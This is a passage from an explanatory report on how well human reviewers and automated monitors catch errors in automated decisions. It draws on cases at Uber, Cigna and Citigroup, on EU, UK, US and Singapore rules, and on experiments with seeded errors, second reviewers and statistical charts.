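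Interviews can also make decisions more accurate. A driver can explain a detour that looks like fraud in the trip data, much as callers told the Allegheny hotline workers things that the risk score left out.

Uber did not fully comply with the ruling. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

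In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million, for deactivating drivers' accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings.

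Uber plans to appeal the fine, Reuters reports (Toby Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Dutch regulator's view was that even a brief, reversible suspension needs a reviewer, because a suspended driver immediately loses all income from the platform. A company might well treat such a suspension as low-risk and leave it unreviewed.

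### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's PxDx system compared the diagnosis on a medical bill with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

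At 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes per claim. Even 1.2 seconds may overstate the time spent on each claim, because the doctors signed denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple code-matching technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. That last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

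The review times are strong evidence that the doctors weren't reading patients' records. Without reading them, the doctors couldn't have caught an error that was visible only there, such as a clinic's typing mistake in the diagnosis code. But the times don't measure how many denials were wrong, and there may have been few if the matching rule was nearly always right.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

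On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. Two regulators traced what happened next almost minute by minute, in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.)

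The trader did check the order. One field normally displayed the basket's value, but its price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Of these 711, 65 were "hard blocks", which no trader could override. The rest were "soft" warnings, and the trader overrode them all with one click. One warning should have shown the total value of the basket, but because of the missing market data it showed only that the value could not be found. A last confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

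The FCA's figures for what happened to the orders are as follows.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open to trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The automatic limits stopped most of the basket, but the warnings, which relied on the trader's judgment, stopped none of it. The system was also spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. An index of European shares had meanwhile dropped just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

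The staff who monitored trades also missed the error. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each oversized order, and escalated none of them. When share prices fell, that desk telephoned other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out why. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

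The trader eventually caught the mistake on a different screen. A risk system showed a position of minus $800 million, and growing, where the trader expected plus $1.075 billion. Both this check and the failed one on the order screen compared a displayed number with an expected one, but the order screen had only repeated the trader's own entry with a minus sign, while the risk system measured what the bank had actually sold. An analyst who checks an AI agent's conclusion against the agent's own summary has much the same problem as the trader had at the order screen.

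### Why Citigroup's controls were weak

Both regulators found that the main missing control was a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the error.

Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. Automated monitors, like human reviewers, have response thresholds, and a threshold that suits one period can be much too lax for the next.

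The PRA considered the failings more serious because the bank had plenty of warning. In May 2018, a desk at the same firm did not notice an alert about a rejected sell order until after a market auction had closed, and the delay cost $2.7 million. The monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them one after another. The bank's own review recommended ranking them.

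A few weeks later, internal auditors examined 19 controls in the trader's line of business and judged that all were operating effectively, although four were badly designed. The 2022 pop-up was also badly designed, but it operated as intended, appearing when it should have and listing every warning. It would pass an audit that checked only whether a control operates, or one that checked only whether a reviewer approved each case. Testers could have learned more by entering an extremely large order in a safe copy of the systems and seeing how far it went. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following a trade through all of them.

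### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup's other error involved a larger sum on paper but did less harm. In March 2024, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete, according to the Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025).

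Citi made a mistaken credit of $81 trillion. One employee missed the error, and so did a second, who was assigned to check the transaction before it was processed the next day. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later (Estrada (2025), in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*).

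The second employee probably never read the amount, since anyone who compared $81 trillion with $280 would have noticed the difference. Large errors are usually easier to catch, as they were for the experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The third employee caught the error while looking at the balances, not the payment form. As in 2022, the error was found through a separate source of evidence, and the extra approval added little.

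Citigroup said that a payment of this size could never have gone through and that other controls would have kept the money inside the bank. It also said the episode underlined its efforts to replace manual processes with automated ones. Automation would prevent the typing mistake but wouldn't help with the second employee's, because someone who approves a colleague's entry without reading it may do the same with a machine's.

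Citi recorded ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. The drop is weak evidence of improvement, because it could easily be chance and the count includes only the errors that someone found.

### What European and British law requires

Uber lost a case in 2023 under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exemption must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

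Much therefore depends on what "solely" means. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber rulings (Metikoš, 2023), explains that under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU widened the range of decisions that Article 22 covers. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

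After SCHUFA, a decision based on a credit score may still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee is involved after the score is produced. How often loan officers agree with or override a score shows little about whether they decide for themselves, so a lender would need other evidence that they do.

The law also gives companies a reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role. The Amsterdam court held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a decision's logic only if the decision is solely automated. A company that persuades a court that its reviewers matter can thus avoid explaining its algorithm. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the broader interpretation that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020.

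The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets out in more detail how people should do the checking. Under Article 14, the makers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that score individuals' credit, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that price individuals' life and health insurance.

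The Act as passed would have applied Article 14 to the systems on this list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Knowing about automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it. The hiring and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment knew that an AI might lead them to discriminate, but the AI still influenced them.

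Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act also lets companies automate more decisions than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. When a solely automated decision is significant, the company must tell the person affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

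All of these rules concern whether the reviewer has authority, competence and a real part in the decision. None sets a minimum error detection rate or requires a company to measure its rate, so a bank could comply with all of them even if its reviewers missed most errors. The Greek teachers in the grading experiment had both authority and competence, yet they left much of the error in harsh grades uncorrected.

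### Bank guidance in the United States and Singapore

Bank supervisors also have rules on "model risk", the risk of losses from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the main US guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the OCC, which supervises national banks, published it as Bulletin 2026-13.

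The new guidance is "risk-based", meaning that a bank should adapt its controls to its size, its complexity and the risks of its models. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers testing models before use, monitoring their results and checking products from outside suppliers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

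The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but neither a fixed rule that raises an alert for every cash deposit above a certain amount nor an AI agent that investigates the alert and closes it.

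The exclusion affects the systems where human checking is least tested. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model-risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems. American banks that use agents for alerts must still obey anti-money-laundering laws, but they have little model-risk guidance on how to check the agents. In April, the agencies said they planned to ask for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

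The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial supervisor, covers AI agents more directly. Its guidelines on AI risk call for controls in proportion to a firm's risk exposure and to the scale and nature of its AI use. A separate MAS framework deals with how firms should authorise agents' actions, record them and escalate them to people. Wei You Pan, who works for the database company MongoDB, describes both in an opinion article in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*.

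### How many human checks?

Supervisors and the firms they oversee disagree about how much to rely on people. Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, told The Business Times that she wants people to check AI processes at numerous points, not only at the end. She argues that more complex models need more human controls, so that a bank can always explain an outcome to its customers and regulators.

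Checks along the way could catch early errors like those in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, but adding checks helps less than it seems to. Suppose three reviewers check the same 10,000 decisions in turn, each catching half of the errors that reach them and wrongly flagging 1% of correct decisions. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 87.5% of the errors but also raise almost 300 false alarms. In practice, they will tend to miss the same difficult errors. Each may also be less careful because the others are there, which could be one reason the second employee approved the $81 trillion credit.

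In Britain, participants at the Bank of England's meetings questioned the value of a human in the loop, and the fines against Citigroup support similar doubts. The regulators criticised the bank's human monitoring, but the first thing they wanted was a limit that no trader could click through. Such a limit works well when an error is obvious, such as a $444 billion order from a desk that meant to sell $58 million of shares. It is much less useful for a wrongly closed money-laundering alert, which may look like any other.

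Wei You Pan argues partly from cost, citing a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for use of the AI model. He would require human approval for decisions such as rejecting loans and making large transfers to new recipients, but let agents assemble documents without it. Pan works for a software supplier, so he has an interest in banks automating more. His main proposal would still be useful to either side, since he wants banks to collect evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only causes delay.

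The disagreement is partly because people use human review for two purposes, accountability and catching errors. Merkeviciute wants someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, and a reviewer can do that even if they seldom catch a mistake. Pan similarly allows for checks that a bank needs for audit or accountability. But a bank that keeps a reviewer for this reason should not also rely on them to catch errors unless it has measured how many they catch.

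## Trials of ways to make human checking more reliable

Companies can try to help reviewers catch more errors by adding known mistakes to the queue, changing the feedback they get, assigning a second reviewer, or using warnings and rewards. Adding known mistakes and assigning an independent second reviewer have the best experimental support. However, many remedies work mostly by making reviewers flag decisions on weaker evidence, so they also produce more false alarms, and they do little for a reviewer who can't tell a wrong decision from a right one.

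### Seeded errors

Airports already use seeded errors in threat image projection, a system that adds fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was fake, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must take more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the US government keeps its performance data secret.

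Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students who looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. For about half of the 102 students in the first experiment, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, which the researchers pointed out after the student answered. The other students got their 50 extra displays in a single block, and half of these contained a T. Both versions raised detection in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In two later experiments, scattering extra displays raised detection from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%, so students still missed about a quarter of the Ts.

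Seeds seem to work by making targets feel more common, since they helped even when students got no feedback on them. Eye tracking showed that seeds also led students to look first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in the seeded displays, but not to examine more shapes.

Seeding a queue with one kind of target may not help people find another kind. When students had to look for either a T or an O and all the seeds were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. In an earlier luggage experiment, frequent water bottles did not help people find a rare gun. A bank that seeds its queue with misread dates should therefore not expect reviewers to catch more missed links to sanctioned people.

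Seeding also takes time. In the first experiment, the scattered seeds raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% from an error rate of 1%, a company would have to add 320 seeded errors to every 1,000 real decisions, which means 16 extra hours of checking at three minutes per decision. Adding fewer errors may also help, but Becker and colleagues did not test this. Someone must also invent convincing errors and make sure that none takes effect.

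*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared seeding with adding a second reviewer, at the same total workload. In the simulated breast screening, 4% of images contained a target. Under double screening, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. Under seeding, one person first read each image, and the time saved went to reading extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share with targets to 44%. Further reviewers then checked the images the first reader had flagged.

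Seeding probably raised detection in both of Chen and Howe's experiments. When the targets were letters, there was weak evidence that it also improved discrimination. When they were fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and discrimination was no better than under double screening. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not deserve a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so it could have missed a modest difference.

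Becker and colleagues probably saw no such rise in false alarms because their target, a T, is unmistakable to anyone who looks straight at it. A misread date is equally clear, but a series of cash deposits that may or may not be suspicious is more like a fuzzy disc, so seeding would probably lead analysts to reopen more alerts about innocent customers.

Practice with frequent targets also helps professionals. Chen and Howe describe experiments in which people who screen cervical cells or baggage worked through a short burst of cases with many targets and got feedback on each case. In the ordinary cases that followed, they reported targets more readily and were better at telling targets from non-targets. The effect fades within a few dozen cases, so quarterly training would be a poor substitute for steady seeding.

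### A field experiment with 290 annotators

A company can also choose which cases its reviewers get feedback on. Epping, Caplin and colleagues tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), using DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were "blasts", which are cancerous. Two thirds of the images simulated real work, and 20% of these showed blasts. Participants got feedback only on the remaining third, which also decided their place on the leaderboard.

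The researchers set the share of blasts among the feedback images at either 20% or 50%. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability on a slider. Each participant got only one of the four combinations.

With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. With 50% feedback, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the mix of cells in the real work was the same.

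Epping and colleagues then combined the answers of nine people for each image. With 20% feedback, the pooled yes/no answers missed 28% of blasts. Pooled probabilities did better, because "40% likely" carries more information than "no". Recalibrating the probabilities, first for each person and then for the group, worked best, reducing misses to about 9% with false alarms at about 3%.

Recalibration uses the images with known answers to correct the probabilities that people give:

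ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. The researchers chose α and β to fit the feedback images. Before the group correction, about three quarters of the images with an average near 36% were blasts. If α were 1, a β of 1.67 would turn 36% into 75%, and every image with an average above about 16% would count as a blast.

By the figures above, discrimination (d′) was about 1.5 for individuals and 3.2 for the recalibrated group. Most of this improvement must come from pooling, because the group correction only moves the cut-off and leaves the images in the same order of suspicion.

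Recalibrating individuals without pooling them raised misses to about 60%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person saw too few feedback images for a stable correction. Signal detection theory offers a simpler explanation. At a d′ of 1.5, with blasts in 20% of images, someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible would miss about 58% of the blasts. The correction may have worked as intended, by making people call doubtful cells normal. But when only 20% of cells are blasts, nine people who each see a 36% chance of a blast are together much stronger evidence than any one of them alone, so the group's average needed a second correction in the opposite direction.

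Nine three-minute reviews of a loan file would take 27 minutes, so few companies could do this for every case. The method suits quick checks, or a small number of cases where a miss would be very expensive. The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the method works at an error rate of 1%, since one real image in five was a blast.

### Why feedback on every case can backfire

These results may seem to conflict with the 2026 meta-analysis, in which feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards missing rare targets. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) found the same pattern with blood cells in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Their participants first saw 120 images in which half of the cells were blasts, and then 240 in which 20% were. Both novices and experts became more reluctant to call a cell a blast when they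 received feedback on every image, but changed little or not at all without it.

The findings are consistent with each other if feedback mainly teaches people how common targets are. Feedback on every routine case would teach reviewers to expect no errors, while feedback on a separate set of cases, half of which contain an error, would teach them to expect errors. Epping and colleagues had no group without feedback, so their experiment can't show whether 20% feedback was better or worse than none.

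Feedback can also keep affecting people's judgments after it stops. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, some of the novices did the task with feedback first. They stayed reluctant to report blasts throughout the next 120 images, although half of these showed blasts. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with images of skin lesions, likewise found that people who had just had feedback on rare targets were less willing to report a target in the next block. If a bank's reviewers learn from months of feedback that errors are rare, they may be slow to adjust when a software update makes errors common.

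A company could therefore stop reporting the outcome of every routine case and instead give feedback on a practice set with many errors. It would not have to deceive anyone, since Chen and Howe told their participants why they had added so many targets and their thresholds still fell. Deception can have a stronger effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated reports of missed targets reversed the usual bias, so that people became too ready to see cancer. But reviewers who discover that their scores are false may ignore later feedback.

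Feedback may still not solve the problem in office work. *You shall not pass* varied feedback in a fake-ID task. In all three experiments, people made more confident mistakes about mismatched faces when mismatches were rare.

### Second reviewers

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The gain shrinks if both find the same errors hard. For example, if each reviewer misses 10% of the easier half of errors and 70% of the harder half, each still misses 40% overall, but the pair misses 25% instead of 16%.

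Reviewers may also rely on each other. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews several experiments on this. In a simulated chemical plant, people cross-checked an automated system less when they worked in pairs than when they worked alone. In one experiment, they cut back so much that a pair together did not check significantly more than one person. In an experiment with documents, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if a very reliable person had already checked the text. This did not happen when the first reader was less reliable.

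Cymek then ran two experiments in which people searched blurry images for a letter E. Only 10% of the 320 images contained one. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, while the others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. They could not see their partner's results. Cymek paired them up afterwards and counted a target as found if either partner had marked it.

People who worked alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Pairs took nearly twice as long per image (15.3 seconds against 8.0) and raised about three false alarms in 320 images instead of 1.6. There was no sign that team members made less effort. First inspectors found 50% of the targets and second inspectors 46%, so the pairs' result was close to the 73% expected if their misses were fully independent. The target was an E, which any careful person could recognise. Two analysts who both misunderstand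 a reporting rule would gain much less from checking each other.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, against 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised fewer false alarms. In the last quarter of the task, Cymek removed the marks to imitate a partner who had stopped noticing targets. Second inspectors then found 34% of the targets and people working alone found 36%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pairs still found 67%. Seeing a partner's answers did less harm here than in earlier experiments by Cymek and colleagues, where second inspectors had other tasks and checked much less.

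Cymek cites studies of real mammography with mixed results. In some, a second reader found slightly more cancers, in others a second reader made no difference, and in one the extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

A company can make two reviewers more independent by hiding the first one's answer from the second. It can also give them different jobs, such as having one analyst check identity documents while another looks for links to sanctioned people. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different kind. Dividing the work also saves time, but each kind of error then gets only one check.

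### When majority voting makes misses worse

A company with three or more reviewers per case must decide how many have to object. A majority vote helps only if each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. With three reviewers who each miss a share m of errors, the majority misses an error when at least two of them do. The probability of this is m³ + 3m²(1 − m) if their misses are independent, as the table assumes.

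| Share each reviewer misses | Three reviewers, one objection is enough | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 35% | 29% |
| 60% | 22% | 65% | 71% |

Epping and colleagues found this pattern in data from students who classified blood cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51% of them on average. Majority votes missed more, and the share missed rose as the group grew from one person to seven. Reviewers of rare errors may well miss more than half of them, so a company that uses majority voting could catch fewer errors with seven reviewers than with one.

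Reviewing a decision again whenever any one reviewer objects avoids this problem, but with three reviewers it roughly triples the false alarms. With more reviewers, a company can require an intermediate number of objections, and can use cases with known answers to choose that number, much as recalibration used them to adjust probabilities.

### Warnings, responsibility and rewards

Warnings cost almost nothing and can make people check more. *Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment in which 93 people, most of them students, used a dashboard that ranked ten applicants for each of two jobs. They had to choose the best five. The researchers planted three errors in each ranking by overrating two applicants and underrating one. Participants had to open more detailed pages to find the errors.

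One group read that such systems can make errors and that they should check all relevant information. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 of the most detailed applicant pages, compared with 8 in the control group. However, they chose no better, picking 4.4 of the right five applicants in each task, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 in the control group. The control group's scores left little room for improvement, so a harder task might have shown a benefit.

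The warned group nevertheless rated its own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. If the same happens in a company, managers may take reviewers' confidence as evidence that a warning has worked when it has only made the reviewers busier.

Another group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment and that they would have to explain their choices. They did not check significantly more or choose better. But in older flight-simulator experiments that the paper reviews, people relied less blindly on the automation when researchers held them responsible for overall performance or accuracy. The paper also cites experiments in which people who had seen a system make errors during training relied on it less afterwards, so seeing errors may persuade people more than reading that they happen.

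Rewards for catching errors should lower a reviewer's best threshold for flagging a case, because the reviewer loses more by missing one. Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested this with people who searched for three targets, one of which appeared in only 5% of displays. When the rarest target earned the most points, people found it faster and missed it less often than when every target earned the same. They still missed it more often than the common targets. The comparison was exploratory and used two separate groups of 36 participants, who had to answer within about a second to earn points.

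Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether rewards improve detection. In one that Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite, deducting more points for a miss than for a false alarm restored people's detection of rare targets. Others found that the rarity of targets affected detection far more than rewards did. The small bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment did not improve accuracy. A company that pays reviewers for each error they catch should also deduct something for false alarms, or reviewers will profit from flagging everything.

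### Delays, explanations and breaks

Forcing people to wait before they answer prevents slips of the finger in simple tasks, but Chen and Howe report that longer search times did not reduce misses in difficult searches. Becker and colleagues list other methods that failed, including a display that showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. A minimum review time might stop the 1.2-second approvals reported at Cigna, but reviewers can spend that time looking at the wrong things or at nothing.

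Changing the question worked better. When researchers asked people which item *most resembled* the target, instead of whether a target was present, the low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people had to pick an item in every display. When people in a later experiment also had to decide whether the item they chose was a target, the effect came back. Asking an analyst to name the weakest point in every file might therefore direct their attention to the right place without making them more willing to object.

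Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should prevent a reviewer from simply following it. Cymek's work supports this indirectly, because inspectors who saw a reliable partner's marks spent less time looking. *Check the box!* cites a hiring experiment in which people who studied the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied and felt more capable than people who saw the ranking first. Neither result shows that reviewers who decide first catch more of an AI's errors. Deciding first also loses most of the time that automation saves, because the reviewer has to work through the case from scratch.

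Reviewers often want explanations. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for more insight into how the AI made its decisions, but the researchers did not measure whether this would help them catch errors.

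In *Check the box!*, people chose applicants just as well when the dashboard gave each one a single overall score as when it gave separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. An explanation is more likely to help reviewers if it points to evidence they can verify.

Breaks, which helped in Mackworth's clock test, would probably help people who watch live dashboards more than people who read files. In Cymek's first experiment, inspectors sped up from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds per image over about an hour, but their detection did not fall significantly. None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers between tasks. Rotation could relieve boredom, but reviewers who change tasks often may have less time to learn what errors look like in each one.

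### Which remedies have the best evidence

Seeded errors rank first because several experiments support them, including some with professionals. Second reviewers rank slightly lower because results from real mammography conflict. The recalibrated group had the lowest miss rate, but that result comes from a single experiment with one kind of image.

| Rank | Remedy | Effect on errors caught | Main cost |
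|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeded errors and practice sets with many errors | More, mainly of the kinds seeded | Extra cases; false alarms when errors are ambiguous |
| 2 | Independent second reviewer | Usually more | About twice the time; more false alarms |
| 3 | Pooled and recalibrated probabilities | Many more in one experiment | Several reviews per case; cases with known answers |
| 4 | Higher rewards for catching rare errors | Mixed results | Payments; probably more false alarms |
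| 5 | Warnings about AI errors | More checking, but no clear gain in correct decisions | Some extra time |
| 6 | Forced delay | No gain in difficult searches | Time on every case |

The table leaves out explanations, rotation and having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, because the experiments above did not measure how these affect the number of AI errors people catch. A company could test any of them cheaply by splitting its reviewers at random into two groups, using the measure in only one, and giving both the same seeded errors. It could then compare how many errors each group catches and how many false alarms it raises.

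## How well automated monitors catch errors

Software can check every decision, and its performance doesn't decline over a shift. But every kind of automated monitor misses certain kinds of errors. Fixed rules miss any error that nobody wrote a rule for, and an AI model that checks another model often makes the same mistakes. When errors are rare, most of a monitor's flags are false alarms.

### Fixed rules

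The simplest monitor checks each decision against written rules. An insurer might have a rule that no payout may exceed the customer's policy limit. The software compares each payout that the claims system approves with the limit and holds any that exceed it. Anyone can see why the rule stopped a payment. But the rule won't stop a $900 payout on a policy with a $5,000 limit, even if the right amount was $300.

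*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured how much such rules miss, using the published accounts of 43 large American companies. Panda made 1,942 copies of the accounts, each with one wrong number. A program then checked 15 relationships that should hold, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. It caught 52.8% of the errors, including every mismatch between one financial statement and another, but only 31% of arithmetic errors and 14% of errors in comparisons between years. At the strictest setting, the size of an error made little difference, because detection depended mainly on whether the program checked the relationship that the error affected.

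The program raised no false alarms, but Panda had chosen relationships that held exactly in the correct accounts. With 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts, because some of the added relationships did not hold even in correct accounts. One equated a company's spending on equipment with its total investment spending, although companies also buy other firms.

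### Charts of daily totals

A statistical chart tracks totals instead of individual decisions. Suppose a bank's AI agent normally passes 2% of its 10,000 daily alerts, or 200, to investigators. The monitoring software calculates how much this number varies by chance, which gives a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. It sets limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, at 158 and 242, and warns the risk team when a day's total falls outside them. Chance alone would cause a warning about once a year. A bank with 50 such charts would get a false warning about once a week.

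If a software update made the agent wrongly close 60 alerts a day that it used to pass on, the daily total would drop from about 200 to about 140, and the daily chart would probably show this on the first day. If the agent wrongly closed only 20 a day, most daily totals would stay within the chart's limits. A weekly chart would be more likely to reveal the smaller error, because the weekly shortfall of 140 alerts would be almost four times the weekly standard deviation of 37.

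Charts don't show which alerts the agent got wrong. They miss errors that were there from the start, because those errors are part of the normal level. They also miss errors that cancel out, such as 30 wrong closures and 30 needless referrals on the same day. Harmless changes, such as Christmas shopping, can trigger false alarms. Real totals vary more than the formula implies, so a bank should base its limits on its own history.

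Charts work best for faults that affect many cases at once. A fault in Allegheny County's risk-scoring tool, for example, replaced families' records with zeros. A chart of how often database queries returned zero might have revealed it, if the county had started the chart before the fault appeared.

### Comparison with a second model

A company can also have two models decide each case separately and flag the cases where they disagree. For example, a lender's main model approves or refuses an application, and a second model then decides on the same application without receiving the first answer. If the answers differ, the software holds the decision and sends the application to a loan officer.

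Disagreement between models can help flag errors that an automated checker has missed. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts re-examined 100 statements about heart treatment that an automated checker had accepted. Of the 11 statements that a second model disputed, three (27.3%) were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones. Because only 11 statements were disputed, the true error rate for such statements could be much lower or higher.

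The second model also has to be accurate, or the useful flags will be hard to find among its false alarms. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models decided whether insurers should pay claims, and they were right 74% to 80% of the time. A second model that was right 80% of the time would dispute about 2,000 of every 10,000 correct decisions. The models got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73% of cases, so comparing amounts as well would produce more false alarms. An insurer's everyday claims may well be easier than those in the test.

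### A language model that checks decisions against a policy

A large language model (LLM) can read a written policy and judge whether each decision follows it. Researchers call a model in this role an "LLM judge". *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank that checks company loan applications in two steps.

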